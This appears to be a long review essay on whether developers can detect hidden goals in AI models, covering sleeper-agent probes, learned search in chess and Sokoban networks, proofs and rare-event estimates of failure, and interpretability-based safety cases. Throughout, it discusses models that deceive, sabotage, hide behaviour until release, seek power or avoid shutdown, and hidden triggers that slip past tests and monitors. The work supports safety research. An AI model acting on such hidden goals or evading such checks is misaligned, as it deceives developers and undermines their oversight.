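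When a sleeper agent receives a coding question dated 2023, Anthropic's probe gives the prompt a low score, even though the model still has its dangerous disposition. The low score is correct because the model is about to write good code. A developer could therefore run the probe on a million such prompts and never learn that the model was a sleeper agent. The 99.3% figure measures how well the probe recognises the trigger's effect when the trigger is present.

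A developer could keep the probe running after release, to catch the model when it starts to think about taking an opportunity to act on a hidden goal. This kind of monitoring could work even if the goal had been dormant during testing. But the probe would have to work the first time on a kind of thought that nobody had been able to test it on, and someone would have to respond before the model did any damage. The developer would also be releasing the model without knowing whether it had a hidden goal.

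Testers could instead create a fake opportunity and watch what the model does. Hubinger thinks some deceptive models would take it, such as those that care mainly about the near future and so will act on even a poor chance. Others would have to be fooled into thinking the opportunity was real, and he expects that to be difficult with more advanced models.

Cooney and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous models may not be dormant for long, because a model that pursues a sophisticated plan over many separate conversations may need to be aware of its goal in many of them. That would give a detector many chances to catch it. I find this persuasive for slow sabotage, but it doesn't help much if the model needs to act only once.

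Deception may also be the wrong thing to look for. A reader of Hubinger's post pointed out that people behave differently around their boss than at home without trying to deceive anyone. Likewise, a model might learn to value tidying a room when someone is watching and something else when nobody is. Hubinger conceded that a change in behaviour without oversight doesn't prove deception, but replied that such a model would be just as dangerous and harder to detect. It might never lie or think about deceiving anyone, so even an ideal deception probe could miss it.

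Smith and colleagues describe an even harder case. A chess program may often play a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without any component that represents discovered attacks. The program finds each one by searching through possible moves. They don't think today's language models work quite this way. But if a model's deception came from a search like this, a probe might find no common sign of it, even while the model was deceiving someone.

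## Finding search inside game-playing networks

If a model's deception can come from a search in which no component represents deception, researchers might do better to look for the search than for deception. In an internal search, the model's own computation generates possible actions or plans, evaluates them and picks one. Some researchers argue that developers can't trust a capable model until they understand this process, because a model that recognises a test can fake good behaviour.

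In 2019 Hubinger and four colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Training rewards results, so such a system could have a different goal from the one its developers intended and still do well in training. Nobody had an example at the time, as Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Researchers have since found good candidates in networks that play games.

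### Testing what the developer understands

In 2023 Hubinger proposed that safety standards should test the developer's understanding as well as the model's behaviour. A developer would have to explain what sort of model it had trained and why training had produced it, and the standard would become stricter as models became more capable. Besides evidence from circuits, a good argument that the training process doesn't produce deceptive models would count. Such an argument might be easier to make, because preventing deception doesn't necessarily require outwitting a model that is already hiding it.

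Nobody knows how to test whether researchers understand a model. One candidate is causal scrubbing, in which researchers scramble whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the model still behaves the same way. Hubinger points out that a useless explanation can pass this test by claiming that the whole model matters for every behaviour, which leaves nothing to scramble. The test also uses a particular distribution of inputs, so an explanation could pass on average and fail in the rare case that matters.

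Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, suggested using the same understanding more directly. Developers would find the model's search process and its internal concept for what they want, such as the user's intention, then rewire the search to aim at that concept. They wouldn't have to prove that the model had no bad goal, because they would set the goal themselves.

This plan assumes that the model has a suitable concept and a search process that can take a new target. *The pointer resolution problem* objects that the concept might be very fuzzy. Wentworth wouldn't want to try the plan on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous, but he thinks it is a useful baseline. The plan also gives researchers a reason to find out whether networks contain search.

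### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network, which identifies promising moves, with a conventional search program, which explores them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. It still played at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It could have done this by recognising patterns on the current board, or by working out future moves internally.

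The network handles each of the 64 squares as a separate token, much as a language model handles words. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it stores information about a future move on the squares involved in that move. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If the guess is right, activations on h4 should affect the network's choice of the knight move, even though the rook doesn't move there until after Black's reply.

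To test this, they changed a small detail of the position, such as one piece, and ran the network again. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run. Copying the layer 10 activations for the third move's square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They did the same for 61 other squares, leaving out the one where the first move lands and the one they had altered. The most influential of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

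They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights for each position. Zeroing only the one that links these two squares lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe could read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

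This is strong evidence that the network uses future moves in these positions, but the researchers selected the positions carefully. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In the puzzles Leela failed, it might have been looking ahead along some other line, but the researchers couldn't easily show this without knowing which line, so they left those puzzles out. Someone looking for a hidden goal has the same problem, since they don't know what the model would be planning.

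Most of the network also remained unexplained. Jenner and colleagues found 78 attention heads, out of 360, that follow the way knights, bishops or rooks move, and showed that such heads help to work out the consequences of the third move. They did not explain precisely how the look-ahead works or test whether the network compares different lines of play, which search requires. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the network considers several lines and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies a lot between positions.

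### How a network plans in Sokoban

Researchers have got further with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what each move does. The network has a memory laid out like the board and updates this memory three times before each move.

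They hypothesized that the network records, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Linear probes could read both from the network's memory. The probes' readings, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five turns, which gave the network more time to compute.

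Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the network's memory to make it choose the long route. In the last layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the player's own route and 80.6% of the time for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions of similar size. The effect was weaker in the first layer, where the box intervention worked 56.2% of the time and random directions 31.5%. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was less systematic. It was mainly examples in which the network began a route, ran into an obstacle and switched to another.

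Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid the size of the board. In a channel for "down", for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go down. The network builds and chooses routes as follows:

1. It marks the first few squares of possible routes next to the boxes and targets.
2. Its weights extend each route a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
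3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher value suppresses the other.

This fits the definition of internal search quite well, since the network generates routes, rejects bad ones and chooses one. Taufeeque and colleagues had labelled 59 channels as carrying routes. To check this, they erased the information these channels kept from one turn to the next, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%.

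The researchers also used the explanation to make the network do something new. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and long routes tended to fade before they were complete. When the researchers strengthened the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level. This is better evidence of understanding than a good score on familiar boards, because the idea for the change came from the mechanism.

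Even so, the researchers call their account partial. They couldn't find a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels (22%). The network is small and does one thing, and they knew the rules of its game.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. But the network doesn't represent its whole goal in one place. In training, it lost 0.1 points for each step, so it learned to favor short routes. The values in its route channels otherwise work much like a score for each move, but they don't reflect a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. An inspector reading the network's goal from those values would have missed its tendency to take short routes.

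### Solutions that the chess network finds and rejects

Even when researchers find a search process, it may not decide what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer ranked highest. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move highest, but the network finally chose another. Using selection rules close to those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

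The look-ahead still worked. Future moves affected the output much as before, though somewhat less strongly, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them. The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes, because the search that produces the network's training targets would have put an average of 93.1% of the weight on the winning move.

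Someone who used the look-ahead to predict the network's move would therefore have been wrong in thousands of positions. Puzzles of this kind are unusual, and the researchers did the causal analysis on only one network. But if something similar happens in a language model, a search with a harmless aim would not guarantee harmless behaviour, because other parts of the model could override it. A model could also work out a harmful plan, reject it during testing out of a learned habit of caution, then carry it out where that habit is weaker. Sandmann and colleagues similarly warn that abilities hidden by such an override may appear in unfamiliar situations or under attack.

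### Planning in language models

Planning is harder to look for in language models because most requests don't have a single best answer or a short list of legal moves. The best-known example is a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They found that features for possible rhymes became active before the model began the second line, and that changing these features changed how the model wrote that line.

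This is planning in a limited sense, since a word the model hasn't written yet affects the words before it. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the study's explanations rely on observed effects and apply only to the prompts studied, whereas an explanation based on the weights applies to every input. A complete explanation of one couplet would therefore reveal little about what else the model can plan.

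Language models may also do without search on tasks that seem to need it. Sandmann and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of a general method. They also cite a case that resembles the forgotten puzzles. The right answer can be read from a language model's middle layers, but false examples in the prompt lead the later layers to a wrong one.

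Some of the search may happen outside the network. A reasoning model can try several approaches in writing, because it reads back its earlier steps as it continues. Leela is a simpler case, since it pairs its network with a conventional search program. With enough time, the full engine solves puzzles that the network alone forgets, so an inspector who studied only the network would underestimate the engine. An inspector could underestimate an AI agent that relies on notes and tools in the same way.

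### From one search process to no hidden goal

If researchers found a search process in a language model and confirmed that it aimed at something harmless, they still couldn't rule out a hidden goal, because the model might contain a second search process. The experiments on Leela and Sokoban show that certain mechanisms exist and matter, but they weren't designed to rule out others. To do that, researchers would have to account for the rest of the network, and current attempts to list every feature fail because of the same problem.

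The search process might also have no goal of its own. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one reader distinguished a model that is entirely a search for the best way to achieve one fixed goal from a model that uses search as a general tool for whatever problem it is working on. Wentworth had something like the second in mind, and compared it to a person who used the same planning ability for all the tasks in their job, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

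Inspecting the search tool in a model like this would show how the model solves problems but not which problems it will set itself. Wentworth proposes changing only the outermost use of the tool, which sets all the smaller problems. That would work if the model keeps its main goal in a stable place. But an agent could also work out its goal each time from its instructions and notes. Researchers might then find nothing in the weights that looks like a stored goal, even though the agent reliably pursued the same goal whenever it read those notes.

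The goal might also be spread across many rules of thumb. The same reader argued that a model can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans if it can perform only 10¹⁵ operations. It might consider ten plans, or a million, so its behavior depends heavily on which plans it generates. If a model generated only plans that preserved its access to a company's servers, it would keep that access even if it chose among them by a harmless standard.

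This is also a problem for changing the target of a search. A second reader gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program with many shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone changed its aim to having as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts would be useless. When the first reader raised a similar worry, Wentworth answered that general methods exist for creating shortcuts for new problems. For example, a search process can estimate the distance through a maze by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line. I think this is a good answer for a model that has such a general method, but it doesn't show that trained models will have one. The first reader thought trained models would probably remain much more specialised.

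Finally, a model can do harm without any search, as a sleeper agent does if its trigger sets off a reflex. People can disagree about whether a reflex is a hidden goal, but researchers who inspected such a model's planning and found nothing wrong would have missed the danger.

Looking for search is still useful. An explanation based on the weights, like the one for Sokoban, can cover inputs that nobody has tested, show developers where to intervene, and give them something more specific to check than a general tendency to behave well. But to rule out hidden goals this way, researchers would also need to show that they had found every search process, that they knew where each one gets its aims, and that nothing else in the model could produce the same harm. Nobody has shown all three even for the Sokoban network.

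### Whether failures look like the pursuit of a goal

A different argument for reassurance is that models may be too inconsistent to pursue a hidden goal for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

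error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence." It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake, and close to 1 if its mistakes are scattered around the right answer.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Errors were more incoherent on questions that led to longer reasoning. Those questions were also harder, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still much more incoherent, although about equally accurate. They conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the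 consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, but the second trend was noisy. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, forum user RobertM argues that in most of the experiments larger models were more coherent or no different. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion.

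RobertM's more serious objection is that the measure is a share of the error, so a model that almost never fails can still score as highly incoherent if its few failures vary. A very capable model could score this way and still be good at achieving its goals. The research team agreed with some of the criticism, and said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

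A saboteur could also score as incoherent. Suppose a programming task has ten tests, and a model deliberately breaks one of them, chosen at random, on each attempt. Each test fails 10% of the time, so the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. By the measure Hägele and colleagues use for programming, 90% of this model's error is incoherent, even though it has the same aim every time. If a model misunderstood the task and always failed the same test, none of its error would count as incoherent.

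Developers may also remove much of the inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers but doesn't affect bias. If variance makes up 90% of the error for single answers, averaging 32 answers reduces its share to about 22%, so most of the remaining error is systematic. They note that averaging is impractical when a model takes actions it can't undo, but they expect other ways of correcting errors to have a similar effect.

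The tasks in these experiments had known right answers, and the researchers believe the models were trained on goals close to the intended ones. They say that bias could dominate where the training goal is wrong, and that extracting hidden goals remains important. Their results are some evidence about how current models fail on hard tasks when the training goal is right. A developer can't use these results to determine whether a particular model has a hidden goal, especially one it rarely acts on, which 30 attempts at a question would probably miss.

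## Bounding rare failures by proof and by tail estimate

Thirty attempts at a question will usually miss a behaviour that appears once in a million attempts, and a few thousand more won't help much. Some researchers therefore try to prove from a model's weights how often it can fail. Others try to estimate the probability of failures too rare to turn up in tests. A proof would be stronger evidence, but the best worked example shows that one is hard to produce even for a tiny model.

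### A proof about the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers (the type of network that language models use) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer and one attention head. The researchers found that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of 1 in its size, and then copies whatever it attends to. If a list contains 40 and 50, the 50 gets more than 200,000 times as much attention as the 40.

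Their proofs have two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation, run on the weights of any model M of this kind, never gives a result above the model's true accuracy:

C(M) ≤ accuracy(M)

The second part is to run the calculation on a particular model, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computing the calculation takes.

The simplest method is to run the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but the number of inputs grows 64-fold with each number added to the list.

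A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the model gives the right answer for certain simpler lists, each with at most three different numbers, it must also give the right answer for the lists that blend them. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³. A still shorter proof uses the finding that small numbers get very little attention, so it can treat all sufficiently small numbers as a group and check only the group's worst case.

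| What the proof checks | Computing operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Inputs that might still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 13,000 |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% | 790,000 |
| Small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% | 5.0 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% | 10.9 million |

These figures are averages over the 151 models. The second proof takes about four million times less computing than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times less computing than the second but guarantees only 70.2% accuracy.

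Guarantees shrink because a proof has to use the worst case for anything it doesn't calculate exactly. The last two rows show how much this can matter. Suppose a model's score is the sum of two terms, which are −10 and 0 in one situation and 0 and −10 in another. The sum is always −10, but adding the worst case for each term gives −20, which can't happen. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this error by moving the part of the second term that depends on the situation into the first before looking for the worst case. This doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

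They tried 102 ways of constructing a proof and found that shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the model. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee also tended to be better for models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. Compact proofs avoid the weakness of causal scrubbing because an explanation that claimed the whole model matters would require checking every input, and the length of the proof would reveal the problem.

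### From an average to every input

A guaranteed accuracy of 95.31% is a claim about a rate. Unlike the bound from failure-free tests, it holds with certainty, but it still allows failures. To turn it into a claim about every input, the guaranteed error rate would have to fall below the share of a single input:

1 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.00000006

or about 6 in 100 million. Below that rate there is no room for even one failure. The 95.31% proof allows an error rate of 4.69%, which is about 790,000 times too high. For many of these models no proof could close the gap, because the claim is false. At the average accuracy, a model gets about 13,000 of the inputs wrong.

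However, the proof certifies individual lists, so we can find out which 95% of them the model is sure to get right. An operator who rejected all other lists would have a worst-case guarantee for the ones they accepted. This would be an attractive way to use a partly understood model if anyone could do it at scale.

There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If somebody proved that a language model fails on fewer than one in a trillion of them, up to 10⁴⁶⁸⁷ failing prompts could remain. Most would be gibberish that no user would type, but a secret trigger could also be gibberish.

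### Why the proofs don't scale

Gross and colleagues' main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless noise. Their explanation of the attention head leaves out small irregularities in the weights. The error was small when they simplified the combined attention calculation in one step, but when they simplified each of its component matrices separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel out in practice.

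*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how the problem grows with depth. The researchers wanted to automate the proofs, which people had previously had to write by hand for each model and task. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. If εₗ is the bound on the description's error at layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

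where δₗ is the new error at that layer and Kₗ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two activations. If every layer could double a difference, 30 layers could multiply an early error by a billion.

The researchers worked mainly with a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They obtained meaningful bounds within single layers but none for the whole model. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron at once. Penalising this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's activity from 30% to 80%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by about 20%. This may make later proofs easier, though nobody has yet used it to get a useful bound for a complete language model.

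Other successors prove narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that an attention mechanism persists when an input changes within set limits, but reports that its bounds are loose even in the first layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a program that either confirms that a small circuit matches a simple rule for every input in a stated set or returns a counterexample. The paper states that it does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end. A hidden goal could lie outside the input limits of the first method or outside the circuit checked by the second.

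### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Gross and colleagues suggest that it may help to give up worst-case proof and estimate how errors typically combine. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, works on such estimates. For ARC, Wu and Hilton (2024) set out the problem and tested four methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

They used language models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words. Each method had to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token. They picked tokens whose probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion runs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have missed the token.

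Two of the methods search for inputs that cause the rare output. They draw inputs from a distribution q that favours such inputs, then correct for having done so:

probability = average of p(x)/q(x) over the samples, counting 0 for inputs that don't cause the output

Here p(x) is the input's original probability. Suppose a single input causes the output, and its probability is one in a million. If q raises this to one in ten, about 100 of 1,000 samples will be hits. Each hit counts for 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001, so the average over all 1,000 samples is one in a million, which matches the true probability. Of the two search methods, adjusting the probability of each token separately worked better on smaller models, while changing one token at a time and taking the whole input into account worked better on larger ones.

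The other two methods don't look for inputs that cause the output. The better one records the activations from n ordinary inputs, splits each activation into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial activations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 inputs. The method then counts how many would produce the output, assuming that the two parts vary independently. The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and it was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

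The search methods performed best, but they would miss a well-hidden trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the cryptographic function SHA-256 maps its input to a particular stored value. Nobody knows a practical way to find such an input, so both searches would estimate its probability as zero. Yet the probability is easy to work out from the function's structure, because its 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs are about equally likely. Wu and Hilton use a similar example to explain why they remain interested in methods that don't search. Their own non-searching method would probably fail here too, because it can only recombine activity that appeared in the samples, and the trigger might cause activity that didn't.

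Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested the first three methods on the same models. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Without this adjustment, the search methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombining method's estimates tended to be too high.

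Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If an activation has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of nine successive thresholds, the probability of the rare output is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Their estimates were less biased, but some were far too low because the distribution they had fitted to the activations didn't match their real extremes. The recombining method is better for a developer who cares much more about avoiding underestimates than false alarms. Both methods would have trouble with a trigger that produces unfamiliar activations.

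Three related papers estimate the probability of rare answers to a fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* samples from a version of the model steered to be less safe, then corrects for the change as above. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) alters the model's weights instead, and warns that the estimate can collapse if the altered model rarely produces some of the failures that matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and spends more of its samples on partial answers that look likely to lead to the failure. These methods can find a one-in-a-million answer to a known prompt. Such an answer could come up thousands of times a day in a popular product. The methods give no information about a trigger in a prompt that nobody has tried.

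### Estimates from structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved towards calculating probabilities without samples. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows the structure needs only about three million runs to measure the three conditions separately.

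A hidden goal could easily make the independence assumption false. If a model takes three unusual steps for the same purpose, it will tend to take all three or none. The true probability could then be close to one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC answers that a full explanation of the model would include whatever links the three steps. People needn't be able to understand the explanation, and it could be as large as the model, as long as an algorithm can use it.

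ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of network there is an algorithm that can use such an explanation to do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of compute. Without an explanation, if the algorithm checks 100 inputs and gets the same output each time, it counts those 100 and draws no conclusion about the rest. This strict standard suits a model that may recognise tests.

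The main result so far is in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP is a basic kind of neural network, without attention. The method starts with the averages, variances, correlations and more complicated statistics of the same family for the inputs, then calculates these statistics for each successive layer without running any input through the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

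These networks were untrained, with random weights. ARC doesn't expect the method to work even for a two-layer network if the second layer's weights can be arbitrary, because the complicated statistics the method leaves out may then be the largest. A trigger that depends on an exact combination of many inputs could have this effect. ARC is working on trained networks, and hopes to build the explanation during training, using no more compute than the training itself. However, it aims to guarantee accuracy only on average over training runs, so the error could still be large for a model from an unusual run.

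### From a thousand tests to deployment

A developer can try extrapolation for a current language model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a model may give different answers to the same query. Each query therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. A query that looks safe in one test may have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and a developer can measure this even if no test has failed.

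The researchers take the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and fit a line to them. If Q(n) is the level that only one query in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = c · n⁻ᵏ

where c and k are constants that come from the fitted line. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved for a tenfold increase in n, so it should halve again each time. One query in 10,000 should then exceed 10⁻², and one in 100,000 should exceed 10⁻¹. A developer who had run only 1,000 queries would know to expect trouble.

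Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all settings in this test, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

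They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For the worst prompt, the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average. These answers are closer to the behaviour people worry about in a model with a hidden goal, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently in a real task.

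The forecast assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real use, and that the ten riskiest show how the extremes behave. A hidden trigger breaks the second assumption even if the first is true. If one real query in a million contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of including it. Otherwise, the ten riskiest queries are ordinary ones, and the line describes only those. The trigger could raise the probability from almost zero to one, with no values in between to extrapolate from. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to show the extreme tail, and their forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the tests.

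The method therefore works better for weaknesses that show up faintly in many queries, such as a model's tendency to sometimes break a safety rule. A developer could also keep updating the forecast after release, which would help if the risk rose gradually.

### What the bound would be about

Even a perfect method for calculating these probabilities would need a definition of failure precise enough for a computer to check. Gross and colleagues had one because everyone agrees on which of four numbers is the largest. Wu and Hilton looked for a single token. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or a keyword from it, and they point out that looking for one sentence misses other ways of giving the same instructions.

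Wu and Hilton suggest that another model could act as the judge. For example, "writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers "yes" when asked whether the code contains bugs. This makes the definition formal, but the bound then applies to GPT-4's verdicts. Let B be the event that the code really has a bug and C the event that the judge reports one. If researchers prove that C has a probability of at most ε, then

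P(B) = P(B and C) + P(B and not C) ≤ ε + P(B and not C)

The last term is the probability of a bug that the judge misses, and the proof doesn't limit it. A model with a hidden goal would have a reason to make this term large. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than its judge could learn to fool the judge, but thinks ARC's research can eventually deal with this too.

A check for "has a hidden goal" is much harder to write, because a hidden goal isn't a property of any one output. The saboteur that refused an improper order to gain people's trust gave the same answer a loyal model would. A check could also examine the weights, but somebody would have to specify which arrangements of weights amount to a goal, and the network that plays Sokoban prefers short routes without storing that preference in any one place. A check could also cover the model's behaviour in every situation, but it would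 need a rule for telling a model that pursues a concealed aim from one that is merely inconsistent or mistaken, and nobody has a formal rule for either task.

Developers could instead bound particular outcomes, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server. Wu and Hilton propose something like this for detecting deceptive alignment. They would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to any input the model might receive in use, then estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. They note that such a broad distribution would include every kind of confusing input, so the definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that no model could meet it by accident.

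A bound on one such outcome would be valuable because it would hold regardless of the model's goals. But a definition narrow enough to exclude accidents will also exclude many things a model could do on purpose. A model that never copied its weights could still pursue a hidden goal by putting subtle errors into safety research, and those errors might look just like honest mistakes.

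## Safety cases and release decisions

Developers release models even though nobody can yet bound the probability of a hidden goal, so they have to decide what evidence is enough for release. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long presented such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

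Developers can argue in a safety case either that a model has no hidden goal or that it couldn't do much harm in a particular job even if it had one. They can also combine the two arguments, but only the first addresses whether a hidden goal exists.

### A safety case built on interpretability

In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of how a developer might argue for the safety of a future model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and sabotage its own safety tests. Sabotage here includes damaging an organisation's work over many interactions, hiding behaviour until release, and undermining oversight that the model helps carry out. One sketch relies mainly on sparse autoencoders. Its evidence is hypothetical and assumes that the experiments turn out well, because the purpose was to find out what the experiments would need to show.

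The developer would train autoencoders on every layer and look for features related to sabotage. A weaker, trusted model would label the features, and researchers would note which became active when they prompted or steered the model to misbehave. Some features, such as deception, would be of moderate concern because a single activation needn't mean much. Others, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active in innocent situations. If one of these became active after release, the system would end the session. If this happened more than a handful of times, the developer would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

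The argument's two main claims are that the model can't sabotage the organisation or its oversight without setting off this monitoring, and that it can't adapt its behaviour to being tested without the developer finding out. To check the second claim, researchers would run each test twice, once starting with a statement that the model is talking to a real person and nobody is monitoring it, and once with a statement that this is a test. Each time, they would steer features linked to truth so that the model believed the statement. A model that hides its abilities from testers should score higher when it believes it is unmonitored.

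The developer would then have to validate the method. Researchers would run it on three model organisms, and the worrying features would have to be active every time an organism misbehaved and inactive in innocent situations. Switching those features off would have to stop the misbehaviour. In a separate game, one team would build misaligned models and another would have to catch them all. These tests are demanding, but three model organisms is a very small sample. A method with a 37% chance of catching each organism would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. To show with 95% confidence that a method catches at least 99% of model organisms, researchers would need 299 successes in a row.

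The sketch also has an ingenious test for missing features. Suppose that a deliberately planted backdoor needs k examples in the training data, and that an autoencoder has to see a feature r times to learn it. An autoencoder trained on a random share s of the data will see about s × k of the backdoor's examples, so the developer needs

s × k ≥ r, and so s ≥ r/k.

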